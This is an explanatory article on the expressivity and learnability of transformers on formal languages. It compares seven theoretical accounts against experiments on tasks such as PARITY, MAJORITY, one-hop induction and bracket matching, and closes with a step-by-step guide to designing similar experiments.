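In 2020, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal trained small transformers on a collection of formal languages and tested them on strings longer than those in training. For comparison, they also trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read one symbol at a time. As Huang and colleagues recount, the LSTMs did well on all 17 regular languages in the collection. The transformers handled counting tasks such as balanced brackets but failed on some regular languages that look much simpler, and no theory at the time explained the pattern.

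Several conflicting theories could explain it. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven of them on one set of tasks.

### Seven theories

| Theory | A task counts as easy if... | MAJORITY | PARITY | One-hop induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | it is a star-free language | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| AC0 | it is in AC0 | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| TC0 | it is in TC0 | Easy | Easy | Easy |
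| C-RASP | one fixed counting program solves it | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| MPC | a constant number of rounds of massively parallel computation is enough | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| BAPO | only a constant amount of information has to cross any cut in the input | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Sensitivity | its average sensitivity grows more slowly than n | Easy | Hard | No prediction |
| *Small trained transformers* | | *Learned* | *Not learned* | *Learned* |

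The table includes one theory not yet introduced, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). Wherever the input is cut, the model must compute the answer from everything after the cut, a fixed number of bits summarising what came before, and a fixed number of earlier tokens that attention selects. PARITY is easy because one bit can record whether the number of ones so far is odd, while MAJORITY is hard because the count of ones needs about log n bits for an input of length n.

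Altabaa and colleagues use every theory to predict both which tasks are easy for transformers and which are hard. They therefore count a task inside TC0 as "easy", even though the TC0 theorem is only an upper bound. They do this deliberately to test whether each abstract model is a good guide to practice, but a low score for TC0 in their comparison is not evidence against the theorem.

### Three measures of success

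The suite has 19 tasks. Besides those in the table, they include looking up a symbol by its position number, computing a Boolean function of two or three hidden positions, adding binary numbers, tracking nested brackets, and answering questions about graphs.

The sample complexity experiments use one architecture, with four layers, four heads, vectors of length 256 and rotary encodings. Each model is trained on one task at a single input size between 8 and 256, using between 256 and 65,536 examples, and every run takes 2,048 optimiser steps. A task counts as easy if, for at least one training set size, at least one of five runs succeeds at input size 256.

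The length generalisation experiments train models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and test them on sizes up to 256. For each task, the search covers three model sizes, from two layers to eight, and nine positional encodings, with five runs of each combination. Only one of the resulting 135 models has to succeed.

Five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, get a description of the task, three solved examples and a test input of up to 128 items. They must answer without intermediate reasoning.

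For most tasks, success means 90% accuracy after correcting for guessing. On MAJORITY with 256 bits, this means classifying about 95% of strings correctly. The theorems concern models that are right on every string, so calling a task "easy" in the experiments is a weaker claim than calling it "recognisable" in the theory.

### "Hard" predictions were more reliable

Each cell gives the number of correct predictions out of the number made, counted from the paper's matrix.

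| Theory | "Hard", same length | "Easy", same length | "Hard", longer inputs | "Easy", longer inputs | All, pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 9/11 | 6/8 | 6/8 | 4/8 | 11/17 |
| AC0 | 5/6 | 7/13 | 4/6 | 4/10 | 8/17 |
| TC0 | 2/2 | 8/17 | 2/2 | 6/14 | 4/17 |
| C-RASP | 10/12 | 6/7 | 8/9 | 5/7 | 12/17 |
| MPC | 2/2 | 8/17 | 2/2 | 6/14 | 4/17 |
| BAPO | 5/6 | 7/13 | 4/6 | 4/10 | 8/17 |
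| Sensitivity | 1/1 | 5/8 | 1/1 | 4/5 | 2/7 |

At the training length, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were right, but only 47 of 83 "easy" ones were. According to Altabaa and colleagues, the "easy" predictions were less accurate because some rest on hand-built constructions that training may never produce, and others mean only that an upper bound does not rule out the task.

Most of the tasks were hard, so a rule that predicted "hard" for every task would have been correct on 11 of 19 at the training length, 10 of 16 on longer inputs and 15 of 17 on pretrained models. This rule beats TC0 and MPC on all three measures, and it beats every theory on the pretrained models. Among the six theories that make a prediction for every task, only C-RASP beats the rule on both tests of small transformers, with 16 correct predictions at the training length and 13 on longer inputs. Sensitivity also beats the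 rule on the few tasks it covers. It is correct on 6 of 9 at the training length, where the rule is correct on 4, and on 5 of 6 on longer inputs, where the rule is correct on 2. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) also calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation its authors know of, but notes that several problems with it remain.

### MAJORITY works, and PARITY fails on 256 strings

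Small transformers learned MAJORITY at every size tested, and models trained on at most 32 bits generalized to 256 bits. This is strong evidence against unique hard attention as a description of trained models. It is much weaker evidence against fixed precision, even though the theorem for softmax with fixed precision and rounding after every addition also excludes MAJORITY. These models were trained in a mixture of bfloat16 and higher precision, and a running count in bfloat16 doesn't stall until it reaches 256, so the test inputs were too short to reveal the rounding problem.

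The model failed to learn PARITY at every size. The failure at eight bits is the most informative because there are only 256 eight-bit strings. With the largest training set, the model processed 524,288 examples, so it saw each string about 2,000 times. Its accuracy on a sample of its own training data was still only between 49.7% and 59.1% across the five runs.

Limited expressivity can't explain this, because the one-head construction described earlier needs only about eight feed-forward units for eight bits, and this model had 1,024 in each layer. The predictions based on star-free, AC0 and C-RASP were therefore correct, but for a reason that cannot apply at this length. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to the real cause, because it concerns which solutions training can find.

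The training recipe must also matter, because Hahn and Rofin trained transformers that learned PARITY on 25 bits. The failure at eight bits is therefore not a fixed property of the architecture. The same small transformers could also learn the parity of two or three hidden positions, although at sizes of 64 and above at most one run in 25 succeeded. When the input instead specified which positions to combine, these transformers failed.

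Models' failure to check whether a particular edge appears in a list of a graph's edges also looks like a learning problem. They failed when training graded only the final answer. When it also graded a yes-or-no answer after each edge, they solved every graph size except 128, using 4,096 examples for small graphs and 16,384 for large ones. However, this version also put the question before the list, which lets the model compare each edge with the question as it reads. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra feedback from that of the new order.

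### One-hop induction and what C-RASP leaves out

In one-hop induction, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and outputs the symbol after it. For *bdabca*, the last symbol is *a*, the previous *a* is at position 3, and the answer is the *b* at position 4. A second hop would start from that *b*, find the earlier one at position 1, and return *d*. Interpretability researchers have found attention heads that perform a single hop, called induction heads, in language models of many sizes.

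C-RASP is the only theory that predicts failure on this task. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers learned one hop at every size, and that models with 5 of the 27 combinations of size and encoding extended it from strings of 32 symbols to strings of 256. The models succeeded at two hops only on strings of eight symbols, and never at three.

They attribute C-RASP's wrong prediction to its uniform attention, which cannot select positions by content. I think the problem in this task is, more precisely, that C-RASP cannot single out the *most recent* match. The experiments use only four symbols, so a program can handle them by keeping a separate count for each. C-RASP with positional operations can even solve a version of the task, described by Huang and colleagues, that involves counting how often each symbol has followed the current one. The impossibility proof for one-hop induction,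 by contrast, shows that a solution would let C-RASP find the last non-filler symbol before a given position.

The results for different positional encodings also fit this diagnosis. Relative encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens, were the ones that worked on one-hop induction, and they can favour nearby matches over distant ones. Huang and colleagues found that transformers with absolute encodings or no positional encodings failed to generalise on a language that also depends on recency, in which the last symbol other than *e* must be *b*.

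The theorem and the experiment don't match exactly, either. The proof requires at least k + 3 symbols for k hops, so with four symbols it covers only one hop. It also uses strings in which a symbol appears twice in a row, which the experiments never include. The theorem therefore doesn't cover C-RASP's two correct predictions for longer chains of hops.

Content-dependent attention matters more when there are many possible items to look up. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for a list of L = 2^m keys, each with a one-bit value, one softmax head can return the value for a requested key using vectors of length m + 2, while a C-RASP program needs at least L/log₂(L + 1) separate counts. They then trained models with softmax attention and models restricted to uniform attention. With 64 keys, the softmax models scored 100% in every run, even with one layer, one head and vectors of length 8. The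 uniform-attention models scored about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The theorem does not fully explain that gap. Sixty-four counts are enough for 64 keys, and the larger uniform model, with four layers and vectors of length 256, could have stored that many. Its failure was probably another failure of learning, which Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

### The best encoding depends on the task

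No positional encoding worked best on every task. Sinusoidal encodings generalized to longer inputs when the task was to look up a symbol by its position number, as long as the numbers stayed within the range seen in training. Relative encodings worked for one-hop induction. For brackets nested to any depth, the only model that generalized to 256 pairs used a start token and no positional encoding.

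On the bracket task, models trained directly on strings of 256 bracket pairs failed, yet one model trained on at most 32 pairs succeeded at 256. The models trained on 256 pairs all used rotary encodings, while the successful model did not. It was also the only success in five runs. Its architecture is the kind that C-RASP programs compile into, but nobody has checked whether the model counts brackets as such a program would.

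"Transformers cannot learn to balance brackets" would thus have been the natural conclusion from the first experiment, and it would have been wrong.

### Pretrained models behave differently

The pretrained models reliably solved only two kinds of task, testing whether all bits are ones and finding an edge in a graph. Both amount to checking whether an item is present. The models failed on MAJORITY and position lookup as inputs grew, although small transformers learn both. However, they could find an edge in a list, which small transformers trained only on the final answer could not do.

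An expressivity theorem about the architecture cannot explain why a much larger transformer fails where a small one succeeds. Altabaa and colleagues point to tokenisation, training data and the effect of learning many tasks at once. When they allowed GPT-5 to reason before answering, it solved most tasks, including PARITY, up to size 128, with exceptions in binary addition, brackets and one lookup task. The newest of the five models dates from March 2026, so these results are weak evidence about what later models can do in a single pass.

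### Fixed precision or counting?

Li and Cotterell designed their experiments to match their theorem, which covers softmax attention with fixed precision, a strict causal mask and no positional encoding. They trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. They did 15 runs for each language and counted only a perfect score as success. The strings outside the language often differed only slightly from valid ones, such as an *aⁿbⁿ* string with one letter missing.

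| Strings that... | Fixed precision | C-RASP | Best run | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start with *b* | Yes | Yes | 100% | 99.4% |
| contain an *a* and, anywhere later, a *b* | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98.3% |
| have *n* *a*s followed by *n* *b*s | No | Yes | 83.3% | 53.6% |
| are balanced brackets, at most two deep | No | Yes | 83.4% | 64.2% |
| repeat *ab* any number of times | No | Yes | 87.7% | 71.5% |
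| contain an even number of *b*s | No | No | 52.1% | 50.6% |

The fixed-precision theory's predictions held for all 12 languages tested, including some mirror-image pairs. Transformers learned "starts with *b*" perfectly but reached at most 64.8% accuracy on its mirror image, "ends with *b*". An LSTM reached 100% on every language in at least one run, so the training data were sufficient for learning all 12.

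The mask also affected accuracy. On strings that start with *bb*, the best model with a strict mask scored 100%, while the best model that let each position attend to itself scored 95.8%. The lower score was expected, because a model of the second kind without a start token provably gives both *b*s the same vector.

Huang and colleagues got results that favour counting. They trained models on strings of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150, marking a string correct only if the model predicted the full set of legal next symbols at every step. Of the 17 regular languages from 2020, 13 have a C-RASP program with positional operations. Models with absolute encodings generalised on those 13 and failed on the other four. On eight further tasks, the results again matched C-RASP's predictions. For example, models could copy longer strings without repeated symbols but struggled when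 symbols repeated.

A communication argument explains the copying result. Suppose we cut an input into two halves of length N. Huang and colleagues prove that in the kind of transformer their guarantee covers, only about log N bits of information can pass from the first half to the second. Copying an arbitrary string requires passing all N symbols. A transformer that copies longer and longer strings must therefore keep changing, for example by gaining layers, precision or larger weights. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* argues that if training tends to find simple solutions, it will not find one that has to grow with length.

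*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same split with longer training strings. Models trained on strings of up to length 200 from regular languages stayed accurate up to length 500 if the language was in C-RASP, and got steadily worse if it was not.

The two accounts give opposite answers for *aⁿbⁿ*, so the difference in results needs an explanation. Li and Cotterell suggest that their longer test strings may explain why they saw failures where the 2020 study had reported success on a similar language. The ratios support this:

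| Experiment | Longest training input | Longest test input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algebraic Decomposition Theory* | 200 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 50 | 150 | 3 |
| Altabaa and colleagues | 32 | 256 | 8 |
| Li and Cotterell | 40 | 500 | 12.5 |

C-RASP's predictions were mostly accurate at ratios of 2.5 and 3. At a ratio of 8, its two wrong "easy" predictions were both for brackets of bounded depth, which Li and Cotterell's models also failed on. The guarantee behind C-RASP is stated for a ratio of 2 and extends to other ratios only if the training inputs are long enough. Nobody knows whether 40 symbols is enough.

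The experiments also differ in their encodings, near misses and scoring, so the ratio may not fully explain the different results. But rounding is unlikely to have caused the failures on *aⁿbⁿ*, because Li and Cotterell used 32-bit numbers, which are precise enough to count far beyond 500 symbols. Their theorem correctly predicted which languages the models would learn, but its proof relies on attention weights rounding to zero, which did not happen in these experiments.

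I would trust the counting account for inputs two or three times as long as those in training. For much longer inputs, the fixed-precision account has been more accurate for models without positional encodings, though precision is probably not the reason. Neither account covers the relative encodings that make one-hop induction work.

### How to run your own test

The disagreement over *aⁿbⁿ* makes a good example of a test that a reader could run with small models.

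1. **Choose a task on which two idealisations disagree, and check that both theorems cover it.** For *aⁿbⁿ*, fixed precision without encodings says no and C-RASP says yes. Check the alphabet, the allowed inputs, where the model gives its answer, and whether it judges whole strings or predicts the next symbol.

2. **Add controls.** Include one language that both accounts call easy and one that both call hard. Train an LSTM on the same data. If it fails too, the data or the training budget may be at fault.

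3. **Test on near misses.** Random strings can hide errors. In MAJORITY, for example, a single vote decides only about 5% of random strings of 1,001 bits, so a model that gets all of those wrong can still score 95%.

4. **Check the fit before the extension.** Measure accuracy on the training strings, then on new strings of the same lengths, then on longer ones. If the model can't fit its training strings, try shorter ones, more steps or feedback on intermediate results. It also helps to set the weights by hand to a known construction and see whether it works. If it does, the model can express the task and the problem lies in training.

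5. **Train at several lengths.** Use maximum lengths of 32, 64 and 128, say, and test each model at two, four and eight times its own maximum. If the point of failure moves up in proportion, the model is learning something that extends. If it stays at the same absolute length, look for a limit in the arithmetic or the encoding.

6. **Change the precision of a trained model without retraining it.** If a model stores the fraction of *a*s in bfloat16, a string with one extra *a* becomes indistinguishable from a balanced one at about 256 symbols. Failures due to this rounding should start near that length and disappear in single precision. Check which precision the attention code uses for its sums, since it may differ from that of the weights.

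7. **Vary the encoding with everything else fixed.** Compare at least no encoding with a start token, absolute encodings, rotary encodings and one relative scheme. Use several runs of each, because a single success among many runs shows that training *can* find a solution, and says little about how often it will.

No finite experiment can refute a theorem about all lengths. What it can do is show that an assumption describes the trained model badly at the lengths tested:

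| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The model gets MAJORITY right, near ties included, at many times its training length | Unique hard attention |
| Near ties of several thousand bits come out right with 16-bit weights and activations | Rounding to 16 bits after every addition |
| Failures on *aⁿbⁿ* start at the same length in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic | Precision as the cause of the failures |
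| The task extends to longer inputs with relative encodings but not without any | Applying a theorem without encodings to a model that has them |
| One-hop induction extends to much longer strings | C-RASP as a limit on what trained models can do |
| The model fits every training length but always fails just beyond it, although a C-RASP program exists | The assumption that training finds the simplest solution that fits |
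| The model cannot fit its training data, but a hand-built version works | None of the expressivity assumptions; the obstacle is training |
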